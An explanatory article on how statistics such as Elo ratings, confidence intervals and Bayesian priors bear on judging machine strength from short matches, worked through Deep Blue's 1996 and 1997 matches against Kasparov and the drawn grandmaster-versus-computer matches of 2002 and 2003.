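# Estimating Machine Strength from a Handful of Games Against Top Humans

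## How a match score becomes a rating, and how uncertain it is

Computer programs have played public matches against the best human players of chess, Go and several other games for decades. The most famous are the chess matches between IBM's Deep Blue and the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, and the Go match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016. None of these lasted more than six games. People commonly take the winner of such a match to be the stronger player, and the date of the match to be the crossing date, when a machine became stronger than the best human at the game. Most of the statistical tools for working out how much we can learn about strength from so few games come from chess, where federations have long had to rank players from scattered results.

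### From score to rating

The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo worked out for the United States Chess Federation around 1960. The World Chess Federation, FIDE, adopted it in 1970. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their average score against each other. That prediction is the expected score: the average points per game a player should make against a given opponent, counting a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, then

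expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(-D/400)).

A rating difference of 0 gives an expected score of 0.50, 100 points give 0.64, 200 points give 0.76 and 400 points give 0.91. Predictions depend only on rating differences, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change them.

*Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games* (Wise, 2021) derives the formula from the Bradley-Terry model, an older model of paired comparisons. The model gives each player a positive strength S, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A player who wins three games in four therefore has three times the opponent's strength. Strengths quickly become large, so it is easier to work with their logarithms. Setting S = 10^(R/400), where R is the rating, turns the ratio into the formula above. *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (Elo, 1978)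 starts from the normal distribution instead. The choice makes little difference for players of similar strength. At a difference of 200 points both curves give 0.760, and at 400 points the normal curve gives 0.923 and the formula above gives 0.909.

To get from a score to a rating difference, solve the formula for D. With s as the share of points scored,

D = 400 × log10(s/(1 - s)).

Suppose a machine plays ten games against a human champion, winning seven and losing three. Then s is 0.7, the ratio 0.7/0.3 is 2.33, its logarithm is 0.368, and D is +147. If the champion is rated 2800, the machine's performance rating is 2947. This is the rating at which its expected score would equal its actual score. The conversion table in FIDE's rating regulations (2023) gives 149 for the same score because it follows the normal curve.

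The formula gives no finite rating difference for a clean sweep. When s is 1, the ratio's denominator is zero, and every finite rating difference predicts a score slightly below 1. FIDE assigns a notional difference of 800 points in this case. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, calls such devices patches.

### How wide the interval is

The best single guess from the score alone is +147, but it is a poor one. If the machine and the champion were equal, the machine would still win seven or more of ten games 17% of the time. Elo gives the example of a four-game match between equals, without draws, which ends 2-2 only 37.5% of the time. Otherwise one player wins 3-1 or 4-0, and spectators wrongly conclude that the winner is stronger.

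A 95% interval measures this uncertainty. Over many repeated matches, the method used to calculate it would produce ranges that contain the true value at least about 95% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson method, which statisticians often call exact, finds the range of expected scores compatible with the result. The lower limit, 0.348, is the expected score at which the probability of seven or more wins in ten is 2.5%. The upper limit, 0.933, is the expected score at which the probability of seven or fewer wins is 2.5%. Converted to ratings, the interval runs from -109 to +458 Elo, which covers everything from the champion being a clear favourite who happened to lose to the champion scoring about one point in fifteen games.

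Clopper-Pearson 95% intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time, but they are wide. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call the method "wastefully conservative". For 40 trials or fewer, they recommend either the Wilson interval, which uses a normal approximation, or the Jeffreys interval, which starts from a mild assumption about the likely values. They also warn against the interval most textbooks teach, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For ten games between equal players, that interval contains the true value only 89% of the time.

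| Method | Expected score after 7-3 | Elo difference after 7-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.348 to 0.933 | -109 to +458 |
| Jeffreys | 0.394 to 0.907 | -75 to +396 |
| Wilson | 0.397 to 0.892 | -73 to +367 |

The choice of method moves the ends of the range by up to 90 points, but all three ranges include zero, so a 7-3 win does not establish that the machine is the stronger player. By the exact method, a 5-0 sweep doesn't either, because its lower limit is -15 Elo. A 6-0 sweep does, with a lower limit of +28, though no sweep gives an upper limit, however long it is.

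Elo published a table showing how the reliability of a performance rating depends on the number of games. By his figures, the rating has a 57% chance of being within 100 points of the true value after five games, 74% after ten, and 95% after thirty, which is why he wanted thirty games before treating a rating as established. These figures are too optimistic. His standard deviation for ten games, 89.4 points, would be right if each game showed how much one player had outperformed the other. A win or loss gives less information than that, so the standard deviation for ten games is actually about 110 points.

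The published number carries no trace of any of this. *Mixture of Masters*, a paper on chess-playing language models, complains that Elo makes no distinction between a rating from three games and one from three thousand. (*Mixture of Masters* (2026) prefers Glicko-2, a later system that attaches an uncertainty to every rating.)

### Draws, and the number of games needed

Draws reduce the variance of a match score. If a player's expected score per game is s and a fraction d of games end in draws, the variance of the score in a single game is s(1 - s) - d/4. Between equal players, this is 0.25 without draws and 0.125 when half the games are drawn.

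In the second case, equal players draw half their games and each win a quarter, so the score of one game has the same distribution as two coin flips worth half a point each. Four games amount to eight flips, and the chance that either side wins by 3-1 or more is 29%, down from 62.5% without draws.

Near equality, one percentage point of score is worth about 7 Elo, so an interval of plus or minus 50 Elo requires a score accurate to about 7.2 percentage points. Without draws, the standard error after n games is 0.5/√n, and setting 1.96 times that equal to 0.072 gives about 185 games. If half the games are drawn, the variance halves and about 93 games are enough. The half-width is roughly 681 × √((1 - d)/n) Elo, where d is the fraction of games drawn. For a six-game match without draws, that is 278 Elo. Halving the interval takes four times as many games. Wise remarks that an advantage of 20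 points would take hundreds of games to detect reliably, while the formula gives more than a thousand without draws.

Draws can also make a result look more certain than it is. *Expert-Driven Genetic Algorithms for Simulating Evaluation Functions* (2017) sets out a common recipe in computer chess, which computes an interval of plus or minus two standard deviations from the match's wins, draws and losses. For a 7-3 score made up of four wins, six draws and no losses, the interval runs from about +31 to +308, entirely above zero. Yet only four of the games were decisive, and between equal players four decisive games all go the same way one time in eight. The interval is too narrow because the recipe treats the absence of losses in ten games as a reliable guide to how often losses occur.

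Very high draw rates cause a different problem, because they shrink the rating gap along with the variance. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, reports that about 95% of games between top players in international correspondence chess, where players may consult engines, end in draws. At that rate, even a player who won every decisive game would score only 52.5%, a lead of 17 Elo. Glickman found more generally that stronger players draw more often, and he built a rating system that accounts for this. The correspondence federation adopted it in 2023.

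Elo's method counts a draw as half a win and half a loss, following chess custom, and does not estimate how often draws happen. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) reconstructs a probability model that justifies this, and concludes that the Elo curve gives an expected score. The curve gives the chance of winning only where draws cannot occur, as in most games of Go.

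### What was believed before the match

The methods so far treat the match as the only evidence. A Bayesian method instead starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the players' strength based on what was believed before the match, and updates it with the result.

The simplest prior treats every expected score between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 7 wins and 3 losses, the updated distribution has a mean of 0.667, or +120 Elo, and 95% of it lies between about -78 and +364. Unlike the earlier intervals, it also gives the probability that the machine is the stronger player, which is 89%. However, a prior that is uniform over scores is not uniform over ratings. It amounts to a belief that the rating gap is probably within a few hundred points of zero, with a standard deviation of 315.

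An informative prior uses what is already known. Wise shows that Elo's updating rule is an approximation to Bayes' theorem with a normal prior. If the prior for the rating difference has mean m and standard deviation σ, the most probable difference after the match is the D that satisfies

D = m + (ln 10/400) × σ² × (points scored - points expected at D).

Two observers of the 7-3 match can disagree about who is better without either making a mistake. If one expected equality and the other expected the machine to be 200 points weaker, each with a standard deviation of 100 points, the formula moves their estimates of the machine's advantage to +63 and -47 after the ten games. Had the machine kept scoring 70% over a hundred games, their estimates would be +129 and +105.

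When the players are close in strength and no games are drawn, a prior on the rating gap with a standard deviation of σ points carries as much information as (347/σ)² games. That is 3 games for 200 points, 12 for 100 and 48 for 50. The prior outweighs the result of any shorter match, so someone who starts with a standard deviation of 100 points should still rely mostly on their prior after a match of three to eight games. If half the games are drawn, each game carries twice as much information, and the equivalent numbers of games halve.

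Elo's book has a table of factors for shrinking rating differences based on only a few games, which is a rougher version of the same caution. For a 7-3 score, the factor is about 0.88, which reduces +147 to +130.

A tight prior is easy to defend for the human's rating. FIDE moves the rating of a player who has reached 2400 by only 10 points for each point scored above expectation. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 42 points on Wise's derivation, or about 70 games of evidence. A tight prior is harder to defend for the machine. Regan describes how designers of chess machines, with few opportunities to play strong humans, had to forecast their machines' place on the human scale. Their evidence came from other sources, such as games between programs, and reasonable people could disagree about how well it carried over. A short match provides too little evidence to settle that disagreement.

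### What every such figure assumes

All the calculations above treat the games as independent. Wise's derivation multiplies the probabilities of the separate games, which is valid only if one result does not affect the next. A champion who loses the first game may play the second one nervously, and a program that always answers the same moves in the same way can lose the same game twice. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the results of any two games reduces the information in ten games to that of about five independent ones.

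Strength must also stay fixed on both sides. Glickman's system lets a player's strength drift between rating periods but holds it constant within each, and Wise argues that people do not change much during a single tournament. That is reasonable for two grandmasters who have known each other's play for years, but less so for a human meeting an unfamiliar program, or for a program whose engineers may alter it overnight. When either side adapts, changing its play or program between games in response to earlier ones, the final score averages over several different contests.

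Elo also assumes that one number captures strength. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, the formula predicts that A will score 91% against C, but nothing in the rules of a game guarantees this. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of a program for xiangqi, or Chinese chess, warns that when players can beat each other in a circle, a program's Elo may rise while others can still beat it. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) compared search algorithms across more than 400 games, some with more than two players, and gave up Elo for this reason.

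The last assumption is that the human opponent's rating is known exactly and that the human played at that level during the match. A performance rating adds the score difference to the human's rating, so any error in that rating carries over to the machine's. Regan notes that, because ratings are uncertain, players with a 200-point advantage systematically score a little under 75% in practice. Variation in the human's form matters more than this effect. A player has, in Elo's words, "good days and bad, good tournaments and bad". Good and bad days partly cancel out over a match, but poor form that lasts the whole match does not. If a champion's form varies from one match to another with a standard deviation of 50 points, the uncertainty in the machine's rating cannot fall below 50 points, however many games are played in a single match. The match also tests the machine against only one champion,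 so extending the result to other humans again relies on a single number to describe each player's strength.

### Winning, being stronger, and being beatable

Spectators want a match to settle three questions: who won, who is stronger on average, and whether someone who studies the machine can learn to beat it. The score settles the first completely. Ratings and their intervals address the second. A rating may not help at all with the third, even if it is based on a million games.

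In game theory, the exploitability of a fixed strategy is how much the best possible opponent could gain against it, beyond what perfect play would concede. For two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it as the payoff of the best response to the strategy minus what that opponent would get at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy.

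Rock-paper-scissors shows how exploitability works. Let a win pay 1, a tie 0 and a loss -1. At equilibrium, both players choose each sign a third of the time and average 0. *Learning Strategy Representation for Imitation Learning in Multi-Agent Games* (2024) describes a player who plays paper two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third. An opponent who always plays scissors beats the paper and ties the scissors, averaging 2/3 a round. Always playing rock or always playing paper would lose an average of 1/3 a round. Scissors is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 2/3.

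The same player's results depend on the opponent. Against someone choosing at random, the player's wins and losses average out to exactly 0, so no number of rounds would reveal a weakness. Against someone who always plays rock, the player scores 67% and looks 120 Elo stronger than the opponent. Against someone who always plays scissors, the player scores 17% and looks 280 Elo weaker. Always playing scissors is an exploit, meaning a repeatable way to beat a particular player without being generally stronger. It loses every round to someone who always plays rock. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on poker-playing programs, notes that a best response can itself be highly exploitable if it rests on a wrong model of the opponent.

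In chess and Go, which have no hidden information, a program that always plays the same move in the same position can be beaten every time with a single winning line, so its exploitability is in principle as large as the game allows. In practice, its weakness depends on how hard such a line is to find. Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly for small games such as Leduc hold'em, a form of poker with six cards. *JiangJun* calls the calculation nearly infeasible for large games and trains a second program to approximate the best response. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this measurement can be no better than the attacker's learning algorithm. Although a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, a failure may only mean that the attacker was not good enough. A champion is a weak attacker in this sense, having only five or six games and spending most of them discovering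 how the program plays.

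## Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1996 and 1997

Garry Kasparov played two six-game matches against Deep Blue. He won the first 4-2 in Philadelphia in February 1996 and lost the second 3.5-2.5 in New York in May 1997. The first match resulted from an invitation from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists. Hsu (1995), in *Deep Blue vs Kasparov, and some thoughts on 8th WCCC*, announced that IBM had agreed to six games at the normal tournament pace. Feng-hsiung Hsu had designed the machine's chess chips and had worked on its predecessors with Murray Campbell since they were students.

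| Game | White in 1996 | Result in 1996 | White in 1997 | Result in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | Kasparov | Kasparov won |
| 2 | Kasparov | Kasparov won | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won |
| 3 | Deep Blue | Draw | Kasparov | Draw |
| 4 | Kasparov | Draw | Deep Blue | Draw |
| 5 | Deep Blue | Kasparov won | Kasparov | Draw |
| 6 | Kasparov | Kasparov won | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won |

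In game 1 of the 1996 match, Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world champion under tournament conditions. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997), Kasparov treated the loss as a wake-up call, studied the program's play and used the weaknesses he found to win three of the next five games. He won game 2 in a long endgame, after a configuration error had left Deep Blue without its opening book of stored moves. Games 3 and 4 were draws. In game 5, IBM's team declined his draw offer after move 23, and he went on to score the only win by Black in either match. By the end of game 6, Deep Blue's pieces had almost no room to move.

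In 1997 Kasparov won the first game in 45 moves by giving up material for advanced pawns that Deep Blue could not stop. Deep Blue outplayed him in game 2, and he resigned. The next day his assistants told him that he could have drawn by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the opponent cannot escape. He had promising positions in games 3, 4 and 5 but drew all three. In game 4 he ran short of time and missed at least one win, and analysts later found a win for him in game 5 too. Game 6 lasted 19 moves and about an hour.

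### What the 1997 score implies

Deep Blue scored 3.5 points out of 6, a share of 0.583. The corresponding rating difference is 400 × log10(3.5/2.5), or +58 Elo. Schaeffer and Plaat give Kasparov's rating before the match as 2820, his highest up to then, so Deep Blue's performance rating was 2878.

Since half the games ended in draws, the variance of a single game is 0.583 × 0.417 - 0.5/4, or 0.118. The standard error of the average over six games is then 0.140, and 1.96 standard errors on either side gives a rough 95% interval of 0.308 to 0.858 for Deep Blue's expected score. This corresponds to a rating advantage over Kasparov of between -140 and +310 Elo. The interval ranges from Kasparov being a clear favourite to Deep Blue scoring six points in every seven games.

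This quick method is unreliable for so few games, but a more careful one gives a similar answer. With half the games drawn, the match is equivalent to twelve coin flips worth half a point each, of which Deep Blue won seven. The Clopper-Pearson interval for seven out of twelve is -167 to +299 Elo. Under the same model, Deep Blue would have had a 39% chance of winning the match if the two sides had been equally strong.

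Near equality, half a point in six games is worth about 58 Elo, which is Deep Blue's entire estimated advantage. If Kasparov had played on in game 2 and drawn, the match would have ended 3-3 and the estimate would have been 0, with a rough interval of -174 to +174. If he had somehow won that game, the estimate would have been -58.

| 1997 match | Deep Blue's points | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|
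| As played | 3.5 | +58 |
| Game 2 drawn | 3 | 0 |
| Game 2 won by Kasparov | 2.5 | -58 |
| Game 4 won by Kasparov | 3 | 0 |
| Game 2 drawn, games 4 and 5 won by Kasparov | 2 | -120 |
| Game 1 drawn | 4 | +120 |

The last row shows why it is misleading to correct only the mistakes of the side one favours. Schaeffer and Plaat report that Deep Blue could have drawn game 1 after the queens came off the board, which would have made the match 4-2. Kasparov might not have saved game 2 even if he had played on. Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* describes the final position only as "possibly drawn", and he would have had to find the moves at the board. The drawing line ran slightly deeper than Deep Blue's search. A rating should count games as they ended, because missing a draw is part of playing strength. But an estimate that drops to zero if one resignation becomes a draw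 is weak evidence of who was stronger.

### Can the two matches be pooled?

Adding the 1996 games would double the number of games and put Deep Blue's estimated strength below Kasparov's instead of above it. In 1996 alone, Deep Blue scored 2 out of 6, which implies a difference of -120 Elo, with a rough interval of -580 to +90. Over both matches it won three games, lost four and drew five, for a score of 5.5 out of 12. This implies -29 Elo, with an interval of -197 to +125.

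Pooling the two matches makes sense only if neither side's strength changed between them. The scores do not rule this out. If strengths were unchanged, the scores would differ by at least this much, in either direction, about 23% of the time.

The case against pooling the two matches is that Deep Blue changed between them. Schaeffer and Plaat report that IBM's team had new versions of the chess chips made and that the machine now examined about 200 million positions per second, twice as many as before. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked on it full-time from August 1996, and other grandmasters also tested it. Gerry Tesauro, an IBM researcher known for his backgammon program, helped tune the evaluation function, which scores positions. The researchers thought this function improved the most, especially in positions that computers usually played badly. In AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today*, Campbell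 recalls that Kasparov "wasn't able to use the same tricks he used in 1996". Kasparov had changed as well. Shortly before the rematch, he scored 8.5 out of 11 at Linares, an elite tournament.

Simply pooling the two matches would therefore estimate the average strength of two different machines, one of which no longer existed. But discarding the 1996 match would waste information, since the second machine was developed from the first. One compromise is to adjust the 1996 result for the upgrade. Suppose the upgrade added 100 Elo, with a standard deviation of 100. Combining the two matches then gives Deep Blue an advantage of about 35 points, with a standard deviation of about 85, and roughly a two in three chance of having been the stronger player in 1997. The 100 points are a guess, though, and a smaller guess could put Kasparov ahead.

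### Adaptation on both sides

The six games in 1997 were not repetitions of one experiment either. Kasparov had planned to use anti-computer play, which meant choosing moves that exploit a program's known weaknesses, even if they would be inferior against a strong human. In a *Time* article that Schaeffer and Plaat quote, he described the plan as avoiding early confrontations, playing slowly, provoking positional mistakes and then making no tactical errors himself. He wrote that it worked perfectly in game 1 but not in the later games.

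The plan took Kasparov away from the openings he knew best. In game 3 he began by moving his queen's pawn a single square, an unusual move meant to take Deep Blue out of its opening book. With Black he chose openings that he rarely played and that his rival Anatoly Karpov favoured, and both of his losses came in these openings. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had handicapped himself. If so, the match score overstates how Deep Blue would have done against his normal play. But he chose this approach because he expected it to help him more than it hurt him, so his losses still count even if he misjudged a new kind of opponent.

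One such choice decided Game 6. On his seventh move in the Caro-Kann opening, Kasparov advanced a pawn to attack a knight. The known reply was to sacrifice the knight for a pawn, leaving Black's king exposed for many moves. Schaeffer and Plaat believed that Kasparov had played two familiar moves in the wrong order. Kasparov later gave a different explanation, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki. He said he knew about the sacrifice but expected the machine to retreat, because programs did not give up a piece without seeing a concrete gain. He concluded that IBM's team had already put the move in the opening book. If his account is right, he was relying on a weakness that the program's builders had covered, and the game is better evidence of how the two sides prepared than of how well Deep Blue would have played an unfamiliar position.

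IBM could adapt too, by changing Deep Blue during a match. Rule 13 of the match, reproduced in Yergin's *A Blast from the past* (2005), let IBM replace any of the hardware or software even during a game, as long as it was not Kasparov's turn to move. The developers said they used the breaks between games to fix weaknesses that earlier games had revealed. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, also says that the team reprogrammed the machine between games. *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the project, adds that before the rematch the team developed ways to disguise the computer's strategy.

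The results also affected one another. Kasparov wrote that game 2 "left a scar in my memory" and kept him from concentrating fully in later games. To Schaeffer and Plaat, he seemed confident after game 1, angry after game 3 and dejected after game 4, when the score was still level. According to *Man vs Machine*, he may have been unsettled as early as game 1. Near the end of that game Deep Blue made a strange move, allegedly because of a bug, and the statistician Nate Silver has suggested that Kasparov took it for a sign of superior intelligence. Kasparov has denied that the move unsettled him.

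This kind of dependence widens the interval. If the results of any two games were correlated at only 0.1, the six games would carry as much information as four independent ones, and the rough interval would grow to between -194 and +424 Elo. In 1996 the momentum had favored Kasparov, who lost the first game but scored four points from the next five. Most observers expected his lead to keep growing if the match went on. Six games were too few to show which side would adapt better over a longer series.

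### Kasparov's complaints and IBM's replies

Kasparov's most serious complaint was that a human might have chosen some of Deep Blue's moves in game 2. The machine passed up a chance to win pawns and instead played a quiet bishop move that he thought only the world's best players could find. Yet a few moves later it allowed a draw by perpetual check, which Kasparov didn't take because he trusted the machine's calculation and resigned. *A Letter from Gary Kasparov* (1997) quotes him asking how a machine that could see 20 half-moves ahead could miss the draw.

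Schaeffer and Plaat did not find the combination mysterious, because Deep Blue could search deeply enough to find the reasons for rejecting the queen move but not quite deeply enough to find the perpetual check. It had spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move, instead of the normal three, because its search had found late on that the greedy queen move it preferred was worse than it had seemed. Price (1998), in *Deep Blue*, reports a talk in which Hsu gave a slightly different version, placing the long search one move earlier, at a pawn capture. Hsu said the machine had been considering the capture alongside the queen move all along. He did not know exactly why it changed its choice, because the rules kept him from using the terminal to find out and the logs did not record what every chip was doing.

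Hsu's answer makes cheating less plausible, but it could not convince someone who already distrusted IBM. Kasparov asked for printouts of the machine's analysis and complained weeks later that he still did not have all of them. IBM eventually put the logs on the internet, and no one has found evidence in them of human intervention during play. Campbell was furious at the suggestion that anyone had intervened.

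The complaint that Kasparov had no games by the new Deep Blue to study matters more for measuring strength. According to Price, Hsu replied that there was nothing to share before the first match, because the team had assembled the machine only two weeks earlier and was still debugging it. The team did have time to play some games before the rematch, but Hsu argued that no challenger for the world title would hand over games played in preparation, and that Kasparov could look at Deep Thought's old ones. Price was unconvinced. The Deep Blue team had a career's worth of Kasparov's published games, which the machine's opening book drew on, while Kasparov had almost nothing to study.

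Price also learned from Hsu that in most of the practice games Benjamin played a smaller version of the machine, took back moves when he fell behind and tried again until he found a way to win. The team then adjusted the program to prevent the same mistake. A record of these sessions would have shown Deep Blue's weaknesses, though many would have been out of date.

Kasparov also objected to IBM's control of the site. Schaeffer and Plaat conceded that a company should not be both player and sponsor, but noted that the same arrangement had not bothered him in 1996, when he won. There were some safeguards. Under the rules, ACM appointed an arbiter acceptable to both sides, and an appeals board monitored the playing hall. Kasparov himself wrote that he had accepted the conditions and that the fault was his.

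### Other evidence of the machine's strength

Before the rematch, most experts predicted that Kasparov would score at least four points out of six. A score of four out of six corresponds to an advantage of 120 Elo. The forecast was wrong, but someone who started from that figure, with a standard deviation of 100 points, could reasonably still have believed after the match that Kasparov was stronger. Their updated estimate would have put him ahead by about 31 points, with about one chance in three that Deep Blue was the stronger player.

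These experts had little evidence besides the 1996 match, because the full machine hardly played anyone else. Deep Blue Junior, a smaller version, played many exhibition games on a tour of the United States, but it ran on much less hardware. A 1995 prototype had lost to Fritz, a program for personal computers, at the world computer championship. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) credit the victory over Kasparov to the chess chips, the parallel hardware, the search methods, the evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. These features help explain how the machine could have been very strong, but they are not enough to place it on the human rating scale.

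Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, had a better-measured rating because it had entered ordinary tournaments. One incentive was a set of prizes that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin established in 1980. The Chessprogramming wiki lists three. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories won $5,000 for Belle, the first machine to reach master level. The Deep Thought team at Carnegie Mellon University won the $10,000 intermediate prize. The top prize was $100,000 for the first program to beat a world champion. *Silicon Champions of the Game* (Peterson, 1997) reports that the Deep Blue team received it in the summer of 1997.

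The intermediate prize had the most statistically demanding test. Hsu wrote in the AIList Digest (1988) that a computer had to perform at over 2500 for 25 consecutive games. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, these had to be games from human tournaments. The 2500 was on the US Chess Federation's scale. Deep Thought performed at about 2660 over its 25 games. Hsu added that US ratings ran 70 to 100 points higher than FIDE's, which puts the threshold at 2400 to 2430 on the international scale. This may be why accounts disagree about what the prize was for. Time called it an award for a grandmaster rating, while the wiki's list of prizes puts the level at international master, one title lower.

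Twenty-five games without draws against equal opponents give an interval of about plus or minus 136 Elo, half as wide as the interval from six such games. Playing many opponents also keeps one person's bad week from deciding the result. The rule had a loophole, though, because any run of 25 consecutive games qualified. Deep Thought had played 42 rated games by then, which contain 18 such runs, and the best of 18 tends to overstate the machine's strength.

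Deep Thought's other results show how much estimates of its strength depended on the games chosen. At the 1988 US Open it scored 8.5 out of 12 and tied for eighteenth place. Berliner (1989), in *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize*, says hardware and software bugs marred its performance. A few months later it tied for first in a strong California tournament, with a performance rating of 2745, and beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen. By the summer of 1990, according to *Gary K.Kasparov*, an article about the machine, it had scored 50% in ten games against grandmasters and 86% in fourteen against international masters. Its US rating was 2552, in the lower half of the grandmaster range. By Hsu's conversion, Kasparov's rating on that scale was 2830 to 2860 in 1988, about 300 points higher. Kasparov beat Deep Thought easily in two fast games in 1989.

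There was good evidence that this line of machines had reached grandmaster level by 1990, but no comparable evidence of how much stronger it had become by 1997. The larger Fredkin prize required less evidence for a bigger claim, since Deep Blue had to beat only one person in one match.

### Verdicts, and the rematch

Schaeffer and Plaat called the victory a milestone, but when they asked whether Deep Blue was now better than the best human, they answered, "No, at least not yet." They gave two reasons. The first, that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances, is debatable, because converting chances is part of the game and the machine's resilient defence contributed to his failure. The second is stronger. Deep Blue had faced only Kasparov, without having to qualify against other leading players, and might have had trouble with a different style, such as Karpov's.

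Opinion among researchers had changed only a little by 2001. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, wrote that programs for checkers, Othello and Scrabble exceeded the best humans, while chess programs played at a level comparable to the world champion's. "Comparable" fits the 1997 score well, since Deep Blue won by one point, though IBM's history calls the win "resounding". Kasparov told reporters after the match that the computer was "far stronger than anybody expected". In 2010, when he also had later matches to go by, he wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, that computers had "challenged, then surpassed" human players during his years as champion.

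In May 1997 Kasparov challenged IBM to ten more games that autumn, with a rest day between games, an independent organiser, and the logs of ten Deep Blue games to study beforehand. IBM declined and retired the machine. Hsu then left the company and bought the rights to the chess chip so he could offer a match himself. He thought a new machine would have a better than even chance against Kasparov. *Awaiting foreign flavours* (Quah, 2000) summarises Hsu's open letter about what happened next. Kasparov's agent ruled out playing for the world title, and after a long exchange replied that Kasparov did not want to be involved in any way. This is Hsu's account, and he admitted that he did not know Kasparov's reasons.

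Ten games would probably not have settled who had the higher rating. With half of them drawn, Deep Blue would have needed 7.5 points out of 10 to show it was stronger, and confirming a 58 Elo advantage would have taken about 70 games. The logs might have mattered more than the extra games. Kasparov had found weaknesses in the 1996 machine after seeing it play once, but nobody learned whether he could have found them in its successor with ten games to prepare from.

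## Drawn chess matches and anti-computer play, 2002 to 2006

After Deep Blue narrowly beat Kasparov in 1997, five years passed before a leading grandmaster played another major match against a computer. By then the opponents were commercial programs running on general-purpose processors. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov in 2000, played eight games against Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002. Kasparov played six against Deep Junior in New York early in 2003, and four against X3D Fritz that November. All three matches were drawn. Several of the human wins came from anti-computer play, which worked better here than it had for Kasparov in 1997.

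### Why slow plans worked

A chess program of this period searched a limited number of moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula that added up features such as material, king safety and pawn structure. It then worked backwards from those scores to choose its move, assuming that each side would always pick the line that scored best for it. Events beyond the end of the search, which programmers call the horizon, affected the choice only if the formula's score already reflected some sign of them.

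Faster hardware let programs search only slightly further ahead. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Kramnik versus Deep Fritz* puts Deep Fritz's speed in Bahrain at about 3.5 million positions per second, or 630 million in three minutes. A typical position has about 35 legal moves. Alpha-beta pruning, the standard method for skipping moves that cannot affect the choice, reduces this at best to about six per half-move (a move by one side). At that rate, 630 million positions cover about 11 half-moves. This is a rough estimate, because real programs searched forcing lines further and cut others short. But eight times the speed would have added little more than one half-move, so the search would still not have reached the payoff of a plan that took 25 or 30.

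Human players looked for positions in which long-term plans decide the game. They locked the pawns in the centre, so that the pieces had few ways to attack each other, and exchanged queens early, because queens create most of the tactics. Exchanging queens also left fewer legal moves, which let the program search deeper, but the extra depth mostly contained quiet moves that its evaluation formula was poor at telling apart. The players then sought small, permanent advantages instead of setting short-term traps, which the program's search would find.

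Game 1 in Bahrain was a mild example. Fritz won a pawn, but its king could not get past Kramnik's blockade, and the game was a draw. According to ChessBase's *The Berlin Wall Holds. Short Draw in Game 1* (2002), Fritz's evaluation did not reflect that the extra pawn was worthless, and its makers could not fix this during the match.

### Kramnik's win in game 2

Kramnik had White in game 2 and exchanged queens by move 8, leaving both sides with matching pawn structures. On move 9 he started bringing his king back towards the centre, where it is useful once the queens are gone.

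Fritz made a mistake on move 12, when it answered a knight's attack on its bishop by moving the bishop back to its starting square. ChessBase's *Kramnik Squeezes the Machine to Win Game 2* (2002) explains that Fritz rated a knight retreat as White's best reply, after which it would have brought the bishop out again and repeated moves for a draw. Kramnik did not want a draw, so he left the knight where it was, gained space with his pawns and had a rook deep in Black's position by move 24.

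Fritz nearly saved the game with a bishop check on move 27 that Kramnik had never considered, and the exchanges that followed left each side with a rook and six pawns. Harding (2003), in *How Much Longer Can Man Match the Computer?*, thought a human grandmaster might have held this ending. But Fritz defended passively to keep the material level, with its rook tied to one file. Kramnik walked his king across the board and won the first pawn on move 49, 28 half-moves after he had started attacking Fritz's weak pawns. Fritz's team resigned on move 57, when Kramnik forced the exchange of the last rooks.

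### Three level scores

| Match | Human wins | Program wins | Draws | Score | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramnik and Deep Fritz, 2002 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4-4 | ±186 Elo |
| Kasparov and Deep Junior, 2003 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3-3 | ±174 Elo |
| Kasparov and X3D Fritz, 2003 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2-2 | ±297 Elo |
| All three | 4 | 4 | 10 | 9-9 | ±111 Elo |

Kramnik won game 3 in Bahrain in much the same way and led 3-1 after four games. In game 5 Fritz finally got an open position with the queens still on the board. ChessBase's *SHOCKER! Iceman Kramnik loses game 5* (2002) reports that Kramnik had 15 minutes left for six moves when he tried to avoid a long, unpleasant ending and blundered a piece. In game 6 he gave up a knight for an attack, taking on the machine at tactics, and the attack failed. He then resigned a position he could probably have drawn, as Kasparov had in 1997. The extra half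 point would have won him the match 4.5-3.5. Harding reports that Kramnik's team kept the possible draw from him until after game 7.

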